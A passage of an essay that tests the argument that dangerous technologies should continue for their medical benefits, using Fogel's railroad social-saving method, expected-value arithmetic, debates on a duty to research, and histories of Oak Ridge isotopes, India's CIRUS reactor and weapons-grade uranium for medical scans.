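# Should a dangerous technology continue because it also brings medicines? The argument in past debates and in AI

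## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

The argument from benefits is the claim that a dangerous technology should continue because stopping it would forfeit important benefits, very often medical ones. Physicists and officials made the argument for atomic energy after 1945, biologists made it for gene splicing in the 1970s, promising insulin, and virologists have made it for research on smallpox and influenza. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) now make it too, because they expect AI to speed up drug discovery.

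The claim compares the world with the technology to a world without it, or one where it arrives later. A hospital can count the patients it treated with a new product, but not how many of them would have recovered on whatever their doctors would have used instead. Anyone who makes or rejects the argument therefore has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. That estimate is the counterfactual baseline, and people who agree about what a medicine does can still disagree sharply about the baseline.

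### The premises

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The benefit is real: the technology prevents illness and death, or will do so.
2. The benefit depends on the technology: other routes would not deliver it, or would deliver it only later or at much higher cost.
3. The benefit is inseparable from the danger: nobody can have it without the part of the technology that creates the risk.
4. The benefit outweighs the risk.
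5. Therefore the work should go on.

In public debate, most speakers state only the first premise and the conclusion, so it is worth checking which line of the argument any objection is aimed at.

A critic who calls the promised cures hype disputes premise 1. This objection is serious because the medicine usually does not exist yet when the debate takes place, and most candidate drugs fail. Someone who points to another way of getting the same medicine disputes premise 2, dependence. Someone who says "keep the research but drop the dangerous experiments" accepts that the medicine needs the technology but disputes premise 3, separability. The objection that the risk is too high disputes premise 4. So does the complaint that the people who bear the risk are not the people who will get the medicine, because it challenges weighing one group's gains against another group's losses. A critic who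 says that nobody has the right to gamble with strangers' lives may accept all four premises and still deny that the conclusion follows. The fact that the defenders stand to make money is a reason to check their figures, but it does not challenge any premise or the conclusion.

People easily confuse dependence with separability, so consider a made-up case. A factory makes a poisonous gas as a step in producing an anaesthetic, and stores tonnes of the gas beside a town. If surgeons have another anaesthetic that works as well, the benefit does not depend on the factory, and the town can close it. If they have no other anaesthetic, but the factory could make the gas in small amounts and use it immediately, then patients need the factory but not the stockpile, and the town should remove only the stockpile.

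Both properties come in degrees. The rival anaesthetic may work nine times out of ten, cost twice as much, or be six years away. So a yes-or-no answer to premise 2 is rarely very useful, and much of what follows is about replacing that answer with a number.

### Never or later, ban or restriction

Halting a technology sometimes means that a medicine never arrives, but more often it delays the medicine, and the loss is then limited to the people it would have saved in the meantime. If a treatment with no substitute would save 100,000 people a year, and a moratorium (a temporary halt, as distinct from a permanent ban) delays it by two years, the loss is 200,000 lives, which is terrible but finite. Defenders of a technology often talk as if the medicine would never arrive. If they count everyone the treatment will ever save as a loss from a two-year moratorium, they can make that loss as large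 as they like by looking further ahead.

The argument's defenders can fairly reply that two years without research might delay the medicine by five, because during a long halt laboratories close, specialists move to other fields and investors leave. Whether this happens depends on the field, so they need evidence about the field to show it. Critics tend to miss that if nobody uses a pause to make the work safer, and nothing else changes, the pause delays the risk without reducing it.

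A restriction limits who does the work, where they do it, how much they do or which version they use. If a regulator licenses ten laboratories instead of a hundred, society gives up what the other ninety would have added, which may be a lot or very little. So if a field saves lives, that is a reason not to ban it, but it isn't a reason against restricting the most dangerous twentieth of the field unless that twentieth produces the medicine.

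### Fogel's railroads

Economic historians faced the same measurement problem with railroads, and one of them developed a method that is still the best model for estimating dependence. Around 1960, most historians believed that the United States could not have grown as it did without the railroad. The economist Robert Fogel (1962) reviewed the evidence for this view in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*. In 1851–52, boats carried six times as much freight as railroads. By 1889, railroads carried five times as much as boats, and many canals had closed. Fogel pointed out that if a canal and a railroad do nearly the same job, a small difference in price is enough to shift nearly all the traffic. The shift therefore shows that railroads were cheaper, but not by how much.

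So Fogel set out to measure by how much. He defined the "social saving" of the railroad as the difference between what it actually cost to ship a year's goods and what it would have cost to ship exactly the same goods between the same places without railroads. As a formula:

social saving = (price by the next-best means − price by rail) × quantity shipped by rail

In an example from *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a million people get something for $8 that used to cost them $10, so the social saving is $2 million.

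The result depends on which alternative one treats as the next best. Leunig reports that for 1890, the year Fogel chose, the railroads' social saving was more than a third of national income if horse-drawn wagons were the only alternative. It was about 1% for the long-distance trade in farm products if canals were the alternative. Fogel then refined and extended the estimates in his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. The estimates are percentages of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year.

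| Traffic in 1890, and what replaces the railroad | Social saving, % of GNP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products from the Midwest to the East and South; existing waterways | 0.6 | Davis |
| Farm products within regions; existing waterways and wagons, valued by the farmland that would fall out of use | 2.1 | Davis |
| The same, with new canals and better roads | 1.0 | Davis |
| All freight, no passengers, no adaptation | at most 4.7 | Leunig |

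For the third row, the famous one, Fogel reasoned that an America without railroads would have adapted, so he studied detailed maps as a canal engineer would and laid out 37 canals, 5,000 miles in all, that would have been worth digging. The economic historian Lance Davis, reviewing the book, summarized its main conclusion as being that without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per head of January 1, 1890 by March 31 of the same year. Fogel's figures thus implied a delay of three months, where most historians had assumed that America would never have reached that income without railroads.

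Two points from the railroad studies apply directly to medicine. First, how much people use a technology differs from how much they depend on it. Albert Fishlow's parallel study of American railroads before the Civil War found that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the total social saving, because good canals already ran along the same routes. The valuable lines were the ones that replaced wagons. Counting the patients treated with a product, like counting the tons carried on a trunk line, measures use rather than dependence. Second, dependence varies with place and date. *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) compares estimates for various countries and finds that railroads often saved little where water transport was already good and typically saved a great deal where the alternative was the road.

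The method can also give large answers. In *Engines of Growth*, Steckel and White (2012) applied it to farm machinery by imagining America in 1954 with the horses and mules of 1910. Their estimate was $29.2 billion, or 8% of GNP.

The main criticism of Fogel is that he counted only what people saved on transport, not what cheap transport made possible elsewhere. The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that the true benefit might be ten times the social saving if the industries that shipped by rail became more efficient as they grew. Leunig notes that David named no such industries, but offers Sears as an example. Its 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages, and its business needed fast, reliable delivery on a scale that canals could not have managed.

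The first well-founded estimate of this came only recently, in Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), which uses county records of manufacturing. It finds that firms in most counties produced less than the efficient amount, perhaps because credit was scarce or because firms charged high markups. In such a county, an extra unit of output is worth more than the labour and materials that go into it, so when a railroad led local firms to expand, it created value that freight bills don't include. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower if the population had stayed the same. They add Fogel's 2.7% for the extra cost of transport, which makes the total loss about three times his. If they allow for a smaller population, because fewer immigrants would have come, the estimated loss rises to 26.7% and the country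 has two-thirds fewer people. The canals Fogel imagined would have prevented only 12% of that loss.

These larger figures depend heavily on the assumption that the gap between the value of output and its cost was as wide on farms as in factories. If only manufacturing had such a gap, the 26.7% falls to 16.5%. Fogel thought his figure was an upper limit because he had allowed society so little freedom to adapt. Hornbeck and Rotemberg show that his figure is not an upper limit if other worthwhile activity would shrink along with the railroad, and this theoretical point does not depend on the exact numbers.

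Fogel's comparison works rather well for a finished treatment. His method normally exaggerates a technology's benefit because it assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old, higher price. Leunig notes that this problem disappears for a medical procedure that everyone who needs it gets regardless of price. For a research tool, the comparison is likely to underestimate the benefit. Thousands of laboratories may use the tool for work that nobody could have listed in advance, and a wholly new result has no old price to compare, a difficulty that Crafts raises about the speed of passenger trains. Defenders of a technology can therefore fairly object when a critic counts only existing products, but they should then explain what the tool made possible and why another tool would not have done the same.

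### An invented example

Suppose a technology saves 100,000 lives a year, and the best alternative would save 70,000 a year now and take eight years to catch up.

Its defenders say that the technology will save 800,000 people over those eight years, and so it will. But 560,000 of them would have lived anyway. The net benefit is the benefit with the technology minus the benefit that the next-best alternative would have given over the same period:

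(100,000 − 70,000) × 8 = 240,000 lives

This assumes the alternative stays at 70,000 for eight years and then jumps. If it improved steadily instead, the net benefit would be about half as large.

If the technology also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 million people, the expected deaths are 1,000 a year, or about 8,000 over the eight years. The net benefit is thirty times larger, so the argument from benefits succeeds on these numbers. If the yearly chance is instead 1 in 1,000 and the accident kills a billion people, the expected deaths over the eight years come to about 8 million, more than thirty times the net benefit. The argument then fails, and it would fail even if one wrongly credited the technology with all 800,000 lives.

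The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss from proceeding equals the expected gain. For a single year, it equals the year's net benefit divided by the deaths the catastrophe would cause.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Yearly risk in the example | Expected deaths over 8 years | Net benefit over 8 years | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 8,000 | 240,000 | about 1 in 330 |
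| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | about 8 million | 240,000 | about 1 in 33,000 |

Using 240,000 instead of 800,000 doesn't change the verdict in either of these cases, but it does when expected deaths fall between the two figures. For example, a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of a billion deaths means about 400,000 expected deaths over eight years. Anyone who counts the full 800,000 lives will conclude that the work should go on, but anyone who subtracts the lives the alternative would have saved will conclude that it should stop.

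In the example, the alternative saves as many people as the technology does from the ninth year on. The technology's net benefit is then zero, while even the milder risk still means 1,000 expected deaths a year, so the figures that justified continuing in the first year now justify stopping. But the alternative catches up in eight years only if somebody pays for the work, and investors have little reason to do that while the existing technology serves the market. The decision to continue can therefore be part of the reason people still depend on the technology.

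If one party stops, some of the risk may remain, because it exists even without that party's work. The sums so far have left this out. Suppose five countries run the technology and each contributes a fifth of the danger. If one of them stops, it removes 1.6 million of the 8 million expected deaths in the worse case. That is still far more than 240,000, but the margin is smaller. If the five are racing towards a single discovery, and the discovery creates the danger, one country's withdrawal may remove almost none of the risk. It could even raise the risk if the country that withdraws was the careful one, or lower it by more than a fifth if the others follow its example or sign a treaty. The calculation should therefore use the total risk with the party's work minus the total risk without it.

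Defenders of the technology often reply that others will develop it anyway, so one country's decision to stop would remove little risk. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but the same reasoning applies to the medicines, because the others will make those too. If patients in the country that stopped can import them, stopping will also lead to few additional deaths.

This kind of arithmetic has limits. Counting expected deaths makes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion deaths equal to a million certain ones, and many people would not accept that exchange. The loss of a billion people might also wreck institutions that the survivors need, in which case the death count understates the harm. And the yearly probability is usually someone's judgement rather than an estimate from a long record of accidents, so a person who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the probability. The break-even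 figure is most useful here because it shows how low the risk would have to be, given what the medicine adds. People can then ask whether anyone can show that the risk is that low.

### Is there a duty to seek cures?

Even if all four premises hold, the "should" in the conclusion still needs a moral reason why a society must pursue cures when doing so is dangerous. Two philosophers took opposite views on whether such a duty exists, in a debate about the narrower question of whether people ought to volunteer for medical experiments.

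In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), Hans Jonas chose to focus on medical research because he thought it offered the strongest case for experimenting on people. According to *Human Experimentation*, a set of CUNY course readings, he still held that progress is an optional goal and that nobody is obliged to enter an experiment for the sake of progress. He thought a society has more to lose from neglecting its values than from falling behind in technology. Fethe (1993), in *Beyond voluntary consent*, notes that Jonas made an exception for widespread medical emergencies and defends his position on this point. Where researchers need volunteers, Jonas wanted them to turn first to people who could identify with the project and commit themselves to its aims.

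John Harris (2005), in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, argued that people have a duty to undertake, support and take part in research, above all biomedical research. His first reason was fairness, because everyone alive benefits from past research and anyone who takes those benefits but refuses to contribute is a free rider. His second was rescue, because people ought to prevent serious harm to others when they can, and research prevents such harm.

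Critics accepted that research is valuable but doubted that this creates so strong a duty. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, accepts only an imperfect duty, which leaves people free to choose when and how to fulfil it, as with giving to charity. Brassington (2011), in *Defending the Duty to Research?*, found a later defence by Harris and Sarah Chan too weak.

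Harris's appeal to rescue applies easily to dangerous technologies, since a patient who will die without a new drug needs it whatever its origins. His appeal to fairness fits them badly, because a bystander on another continent, who may die in an accident and may never be able to afford the medicine, is not free riding on anyone. Jonas's position looks stronger here than in its original setting, because bystanders cannot refuse a catastrophe the way volunteers can refuse an experiment. His exception for emergencies is harder to defend. If an epidemic that kills 100,000 people changes what people owe one another, it is hard to see why a disease that kills 100,000 every year does not.

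Deaths from delaying a technology are real but hard to see. If a woman dies of a disease a year before the treatment arrives, the statistics record the disease as the cause, not the delay. An accident has a date, a place and a list of victims, and some official has to answer for it. Officials therefore have good reason to fear an accident more than a delay, even where the delay kills more people. Defenders of a technology are right to insist on this, but they can count only the deaths that the alternative would not have prevented. It is just as hard to see who is alive because an accident did not happen. Philosophers also dispute whether delaying a cure harms the people who die waiting or only fails to help them.

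### Why precedents mislead

Both sides in these debates cite history, but a past decision should be judged by what people could have known when they made it. A defender will say that people worried about some earlier technology, that scientists went ahead, and that the result was medicines and no disaster. The people who made that decision could not know how it would turn out. A good outcome does not show that the decision was sensible, since a person who plays Russian roulette once will survive five times out of six.

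A clean record is also limited evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a technology has run for 75 years without a catastrophe. The chance of such a record would be about 99% if the true risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, and still about 93% if it were 1 in 1,000 a year. The record therefore hardly helps to distinguish between the two risks, and both would be too high in the invented example above, with a toll of a billion.

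The problem is worse for the largest catastrophes, because nobody would be left to cite them. Imagine a hundred civilisations that each take ten gambles, every gamble with a 10% chance of extinction. About 35 of them survive. Historians in those 35 would find ten warnings and no catastrophes, exactly as they would if the gambles had been safe. Philosophers disagree about how much the survivors can infer from having survived, but an unbroken run of successes is, at the least, much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

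The historical record is also missing evidence on the other side. When a government permanently stops a line of research, nobody can identify the cures it would have led to, so the halt will seem in retrospect to have sacrificed little, whether or not it did.

Precedents are more reliable evidence about the earlier premises, because there are records of whether the medicine arrived, whether doctors had another way to get it, and whether somebody later made it without the hazard. In several of the old disputes, those records now go back decades.

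## Radioisotopes and the American atomic energy programme after 1945

The oldest of these disputes is about the atomic bomb. In 1946 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, began selling radioactive materials from one of its reactors to hospitals and laboratories. For the next decade American officials presented these materials as the peaceful benefit of building the bomb.

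Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons, and they behave alike in chemical reactions. Some of them, called radioisotopes, are unstable and give off radiation as they decay. Doctors can trace where a compound goes in the body by replacing one of its ordinary atoms with a radioactive one and following the radiation with a detector. They also use radiation from radioisotopes as a treatment, to kill cells. Radioactive iodine is useful for both because the thyroid gland collects iodine. A small dose shows how well the gland is working, and a large dose destroys part of an overactive gland.

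### Medical isotopes before the reactor

Doctors were using radioisotopes before anyone had built a reactor. In 1936 Saul Hertz, a thyroid specialist in Boston, asked the physicist Karl Compton whether iodine could be made radioactive, as Mattes, Philippe and Rentetzi (2026) recount in *'Building the atomic clinic'*. Compton replied a month later that it could. Hertz and the physicist Arthur Roberts then made small amounts of radioactive iodine using neutrons from a mixture of radium and beryllium. *Celebrating eighty years of radionuclide therapy and the work of Saul Hertz* describes their experiments on rabbits, which confirmed that the thyroid concentrates radioactive iodine.

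In California, the physician John Lawrence gave radioactive phosphorus to leukaemia patients. It came from the cyclotron, a machine his brother Ernest had invented, which accelerates charged particles and fires them at a target so that some of the target's atoms become radioactive. The Berkeley laboratory also shipped iodine-131 across the country to the Massachusetts group, according to *A Review of the History of Radioactive Iodine Theranostics*. (The number after an element's name counts the protons and neutrons in the nucleus.)

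The American Nuclear Society reports that demand in the reactor's first years was highest for carbon-14, iodine-131 and phosphorus-32. Cyclotrons had already produced all three, but only in very small amounts. After the war, British biologists still relied on a cyclotron at Cambridge for minute supplies of phosphorus-32 and sodium-24, and an American physicist described the biologists as "materially handicapped".

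### The Oak Ridge shipments

The reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started up in November 1943 as a pilot plant for the much larger reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state. Its operators could also make radioisotopes by exposing other materials to its neutrons. In June 1946 the Manhattan Project advertised about a hundred isotopes in the journal *Science*. On 2 August, the day after President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, officials staged the first sale in front of the reactor, with dozens of reporters watching. A cancer hospital in St. Louis paid $367 for a millicurie of carbon-14, an almost invisible speck that *Time* reported would not cure cancer.

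The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan Project in January 1947, quickly expanded the distribution of radioisotopes. Oak Ridge made over a thousand shipments in the first year and nearly 30,000 by the end of 1951. The total was nearly 64,000 by 1955, according to the publisher's summary of Angela Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013), the main history of the programme.

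The AEC created much of this demand itself. Inside Science's *A Forgotten Legacy*, which draws on Creager's book, reports that the agency sold the most popular isotopes for less than they cost to produce and trained scientists to handle them. From 1948 it charged only for shipping when isotopes were for cancer research, diagnosis or therapy. Creager doubts that radioisotopes would have spread so widely without this promotion. The shipment figures therefore reflect use at a subsidised price and don't show how much users depended on the reactor.

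### What the reactor added

The AEC estimated that the Oak Ridge reactor could produce as much carbon-14 as a thousand cyclotrons, at about one ten-thousandth of the price. The AEC was selling the isotopes, and its prices did not cover the cost of building the reactor, but the difference was far too large for accounting to explain. If the same ratio applied to the first sale, the small sample that the hospital bought for $367 would have cost about $3.7 million from a cyclotron.

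Fogel's formula would greatly overstate the benefit here, because hardly anyone would have bought carbon-14 at cyclotron prices. Without the reactor, fewer laboratories would have had carbon-14, and those that did would have worked more slowly.

Cyclotrons were enough to begin two well-known research projects, though not necessarily to finish them. The chemist Melvin Calvin began studying photosynthesis in 1945 with carbon-14 from the Berkeley cyclotron, and soon switched to carbon-14 from Oak Ridge. He fed radioactive carbon dioxide to algae, killed them after varying lengths of time, and looked at which compounds had taken up the carbon. By 1958 his group had worked out every step by which most plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson released phosphorus-32 into a Connecticut pond to see how phosphorus moved through water, mud and algae. He also started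 with isotopes from a cyclotron, and got better data when Oak Ridge gave him a larger and more reliable supply.

| Isotope | Main use | Supply before the reactor | What reactors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus-32 | Treating blood disorders; tracing DNA | Small amounts from cyclotrons | Regular supply in quantity |
| Iodine-131 | Testing and treating the thyroid | Small amounts from cyclotrons | Regular supply in quantity |
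| Carbon-14 | Tracing chemical reactions in living things | Minute amounts, at very high cost | Enough for ordinary laboratories |
| Cobalt-60 | Beams of radiation aimed at tumours | No medical supply; doctors used radium and X-rays | Strong, relatively cheap sources |
| Technetium-99m | Scans of the heart, bones and other organs | No medical supply | Routine scanning, even in regional hospitals |

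The reactor mattered most for the isotopes in the last two rows, which came into wide use in the 1950s and 1960s. Cobalt-60 gave hospitals a powerful beam without the expense of radium, though linear accelerators, which need no radioactive source, later replaced it in most rich countries. Technetium-99m decays within hours, but hospitals can draw it from a portable generator containing its longer-lived parent isotope, molybdenum-99. Reactors have often made molybdenum-99 from weapons-grade uranium.

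Without reactors, people would presumably have built more and better cyclotrons after 1945, much as Fogel's America would have dug more canals. Hospitals now use cyclotrons to make the short-lived isotopes for positron emission tomography, a common cancer scan. Researchers could also have traced compounds with stable isotopes, which need no reactor. But detecting those took more expertise, and more elaborate instruments than a Geiger counter or X-ray film, and Creager thinks that relying on stable isotopes would have limited the method to fewer scientists.

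### Cancer cures and what came instead

Less than a week after the bombing of Hiroshima, the *Dallas Morning News* printed a cartoon of cancer, drawn as a skeleton, running from the rays of atomic energy. The same hope persisted ten years later. In *The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom*, an article for *Look* magazine, Woodbury (1955) foresaw "cancer a thing of the past" and teeth that did not decay.

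Specialists were more careful. Mitchell (1947), a Cambridge radiotherapist, wrote in *Applications of Recent Advances in Nuclear Physics to Cancer Research* that reactors would provide new tools for investigation and new agents that might be useful in treatment. He put tracing first in his list of likely uses. *Time* reported in 1946 that medicine needed isotopes mainly to study basic biological processes, though they might also cure disease.

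The careful forecasts were right. Doctors had hoped that a swallowed or injected isotope would collect in a tumour and destroy it from the inside, but few tumours take up a particular element the way the thyroid takes up iodine. As external radiation and chemotherapy improved, doctors gradually abandoned most of these treatments. Mattes and colleagues note that a few stayed in routine use, notably for thyroid and blood cancers.

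Radioisotopes did much better in diagnosis, where doctors now carry out about 40 million procedures a year with technetium-99m. In the laboratory, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used phosphorus-32 from Oak Ridge in the 1952 experiments that convinced most biologists that genes are made of DNA. Radioisotopes then became standard tools of genetics, and they also showed how the body absorbs iron. Some of that knowledge came from experiments on people who had not agreed to take part. A presidential panel in the 1990s found that researchers had exposed people to radiation, sometimes without their knowledge, according to Princeton University's *Beyond the bomb*. In some experiments of the period, researchers gave radioactive iron to pregnant women.

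These medical gains were large and lasting, and a critic who points only to the missing cancer cure leaves most of them out. It is harder to say how many more lives they saved than the alternatives would have. A scan rarely saves a patient by itself. The biologist Allan Spradling finds it hard to name a discovery that rests only on radioisotopes, although he says they contributed strongly to a vast amount of biology. Some treatments also had good substitutes. Surgeons in Taiwan, for instance, kept operating on overactive thyroids after radioactive iodine arrived, because they had long experience with the operation and the isotope was expensive.

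### Which decision the isotopes supported

Creager concluded that radioisotopes would never have had such an impact without the Second World War, which greatly sped up nuclear technology. This is plausible. According to the historian Néstor Herran, isotopes were the only significant civilian use of reactors for more than ten years. It is hard to imagine who would have paid for a reactor in the 1940s just to supply laboratories. Without the bomb project, the isotopes would probably have come years later.

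By 1946 the wartime bomb project was over and the Oak Ridge reactor already existed. To keep producing isotopes, the United States only had to run that one fairly small reactor. It didn't have to run the plutonium reactors at Hanford, test weapons or build a hydrogen bomb. If it had stopped making bombs in 1946 and kept the Oak Ridge reactor, patients and biologists would still have received nearly all the isotopes that the Atomic Energy Commission later sent them.

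The weapons did not depend on the isotopes either. The United States built its arsenal because it feared the Soviet Union, and it would have done so even if the reactor had never produced isotopes for medicine. An AEC document of 1947 described the agency's leading position in isotopes as "forced upon it more or less by accident". AEC officials therefore seldom needed to claim that weapons should continue because hospitals wanted radioactive phosphorus, and it would be unfair to accuse the agency of defending the bomb with a bad medical argument.

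The isotopes improved the reputation of atomic energy as a whole. Many Manhattan Project scientists wanted civilians rather than soldiers to control it, and a peaceful product helped their case. In 1951 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) drafted a press release that called isotopes the most important contribution of atomic energy to peacetime welfare. As late as 1970, the AEC's *Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* complained that the public had paid too much attention to the military uses of atomic energy, and it offered to correct that. This publicity made the weapons programme look more legitimate without giving any reason for it. People who admired the hospital work could come to think better of the agency, even though most of what it made was for bombs.

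### The quarrel over exports

The medical benefits did influence one decision, which was whether to send isotopes abroad. The Atomic Energy Act banned exports of material that could fuel a bomb but allowed the AEC to distribute by-products. By mid-1947, Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled orders from foreign buyers, 73 of them for medical research and therapy. *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009) describes this history.

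David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, wanted to fill the foreign orders for isotopes. He thought sharing them would strengthen alliances in Europe, in the spirit of the Marshall Plan. Commissioner Lewis Strauss, a financier and admiral, opposed exporting them. None of the isotopes on the proposed list could directly help anyone build a bomb, but working with them would give foreign scientists useful experience. Strauss also pointed out that the AEC could not control where a shipment finally went. On 19 August 1947 the commissioners voted four to one to export. The majority's reasons were mostly diplomatic. Refusing would give unfriendly countries material for propaganda, and Canada had just started its own reactor. Two weeks later, Truman announced the decision at a cancer congress and presented it as a step for medical and biological research.

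About nine-tenths of the exported isotopes went to medical therapy or physiological research. But the AEC required foreign laboratories to report their results twice a year and admit visiting scientists, which also let the American government see what they were doing.

In April 1949 the AEC sent one millicurie of radioactive iron to a Norwegian military laboratory for research on steel that might be used in jet engines. Strauss found the entry in the shipping records. His ally Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the AEC, with some justification, of breaking the President's promise that exports would be almost entirely medical. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, disputed the danger, telling Congress that isotopes were no more useful for military atomic energy than a shovel. Three months later, news of the first Soviet atomic bomb strengthened suspicions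 that disloyal scientists had given secrets away.

Because the United States restricted isotope exports, foreign buyers went to Britain and Canada, which had fewer rules and matched American prices. Within a year of starting its export programme, the British centre at Harwell was sending more isotopes abroad than Oak Ridge. The American restrictions caused some delay for foreign patients and researchers, but once other countries could supply them, the delay shrank and the restrictions lost their effect on security.

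### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower said that the United States and the Soviet Union should both contribute nuclear material to a common pool for peaceful uses. Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act the following year. Creager explains that the United States began offering other countries the technology and materials to build reactors and produce their own isotopes because it had failed to become the world's main supplier. Strauss, who had earlier fought over a millicurie of radioactive iron, was by then chairman of the AEC.

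A country that imports isotopes gets the medical benefit and almost nothing that helps it make a bomb, but one that imports a reactor can make both isotopes and plutonium. The neutrons that turn cobalt into cobalt-60 also turn the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium-239. A large reactor that runs on natural uranium makes enough plutonium for weapons, though its owner must first extract it from the used fuel.

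Canada supplied India with such a reactor, CIRUS, which started in 1960 with heavy water from the United States. In *'A heart within, a God overhead'*, a history of Indian nuclear medicine, Patil (2026) reports that CIRUS made India one of the first developing countries to produce radioisotopes on an industrial scale. Homi Bhabha, who led the country's atomic programme, brought a major cancer hospital in Bombay under his department. When a member of parliament argued that universities or medical research centres could do the biological work, Prime Minister Nehru replied that research towards a cancer cure needed a concentrated effort. Patil argues that promises of better medicine helped legitimise the atomic programme, much as they had in the United States.

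On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India had promised Canada to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Their agreement had not provided for international inspections. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation.

Indian patients had not needed a reactor of that size. Harwell had sent Indian hospitals small shipments in the early 1950s, and Apsara, a much smaller Indian reactor, had made some isotopes from 1956. After CIRUS opened, the main obstacle in Bombay was equipment. An American expert who visited in 1968 found the scanners "badly outdated". They were so slow that doctors could use only compounds of iodine-131, for scans of the liver and thyroid. The hospital's first modern camera, installed in 1970, probably helped its patients more than extra isotopes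 would have. In 1976 the head of the atomic energy department asked whether nuclear medicine was worth its cost in a country with such pressing public health problems.

The defenders of CIRUS had one good medical argument, that short-lived isotopes lose their strength on a long journey. By 1951 the AEC had noticed that Britain supplied them to western Europe while the United States supplied Latin America. But a small reactor could have met much of the need for a nearby supply while producing plutonium more slowly. Even without CIRUS, India would have had political reasons to want a bomb after China tested one in 1964, and its engineers might have found another source of plutonium. CIRUS may therefore have hastened the Indian bomb rather than made it possible.

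After the test, the main exporting countries agreed on stricter rules for nuclear sales, including international inspection of the reactors they supplied. A reactor can still make isotopes while inspectors check that nobody has diverted its fuel, so Canada could have demanded inspections in the 1950s with little or no harm to Indian patients.

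## Weapons-grade uranium for medical scans

A later dispute, over technetium-99m, the isotope doctors use most for scans, was also about whether governments could reduce a nuclear danger without much harm to patients. For decades, suppliers made the isotope from uranium enriched enough for a nuclear weapon. In 2005 Congress relaxed the controls on exporting that uranium, after senators and medical societies warned that patients depended on it. By 2023 all the major producers had switched to less enriched uranium, and hospitals were still doing the scans.

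### From a uranium target to a scan

Molybdenum-99 production starts with a target, usually a thin aluminium plate with uranium sealed inside. The plate is typically 10 to 15 cm long and 1 to 2 mm thick, according to *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016), a study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. A research reactor exposes the target to neutrons for about a week. The neutrons split atoms of uranium-235, and about 6 in every 100 splits produce an atom of molybdenum-99. A processing plant then dissolves the target, filters out the uranium and purifies the molybdenum.

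Another factory loads the molybdenum into portable generators that go to hospitals and pharmacies, where it keeps decaying into technetium-99m. Staff wash out the technetium with salt water, attach it to a compound that collects in the heart, the bones or another organ, and inject it into the patient. A camera outside the body picks up the technetium's gamma rays.

According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Senate Report 111-120* (2010), molybdenum-99 has a half-life of about 66 hours and technetium-99m has one of about six hours. Only about 3% of the molybdenum is left after two weeks, so nobody can stockpile it. Reactors have to keep making more, and hospitals notice an interruption within days. In 2010 the United States was using half of the world's supply, but it had produced none since 1989.

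### Why the enrichment matters

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and uranium enriched to less than 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU). Most large producers used targets enriched to about 93%, which is also suitable for weapons. A target with more uranium-235 yields more molybdenum, so with HEU producers could make a lot of it from a few small plates.

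HEU is a proliferation danger because getting the material is the hardest part of making a bomb with it. The simplest design only has to drive two pieces together quickly, and the United States was confident enough in it to use it on Hiroshima without a test. A bomb made from LEU enriched to just under 20% would be impractical because it would need hundreds of kilograms of uranium. Someone who stole LEU would have to enrich it further, which takes an industrial plant that terrorists do not have. Some governments do have such plants, so LEU is much less dangerous than HEU but not harmless. LEU targets also create about fifty times as much plutonium and similar elements as HEU targets for each unit of molybdenum, though still far too little plutonium for a weapon.

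According to estimates from the 2000s, medical targets contained roughly 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU as its rough threshold for one bomb. That is about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, so the world's hospitals relied each year on enough HEU for one or two bombs.

The reactor uses up only a few percent of the uranium-235 in a target, so the waste is still highly enriched, and a decade's worth could contain enough for more than a dozen bombs. Its radioactivity deters thieves at first but fades over the years. No theft of HEU from the medical supply chain is publicly known. In November 2007, however, armed intruders broke into Pelindaba in South Africa, though they left without any uranium. The site makes medical isotopes and also stores HEU from the country's former weapons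 programme.

### The Senate debate of 2005

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 restricted American exports of highly enriched uranium without ending them. A foreign producer could still buy it if no suitable low-enriched uranium target existed yet, the producer had promised to switch to one when it became available, and the United States was working on one. Charles Schumer, then a congressman from New York, wrote this provision.

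In 2005 Richard Burr of North Carolina championed a section of a new energy bill that lifted these requirements for medical isotope producers in Canada, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Germany. Schumer (2005), by then a senator, drafted an amendment to strike the section, and Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, joined him. The Senate debated the amendment on 23 June.

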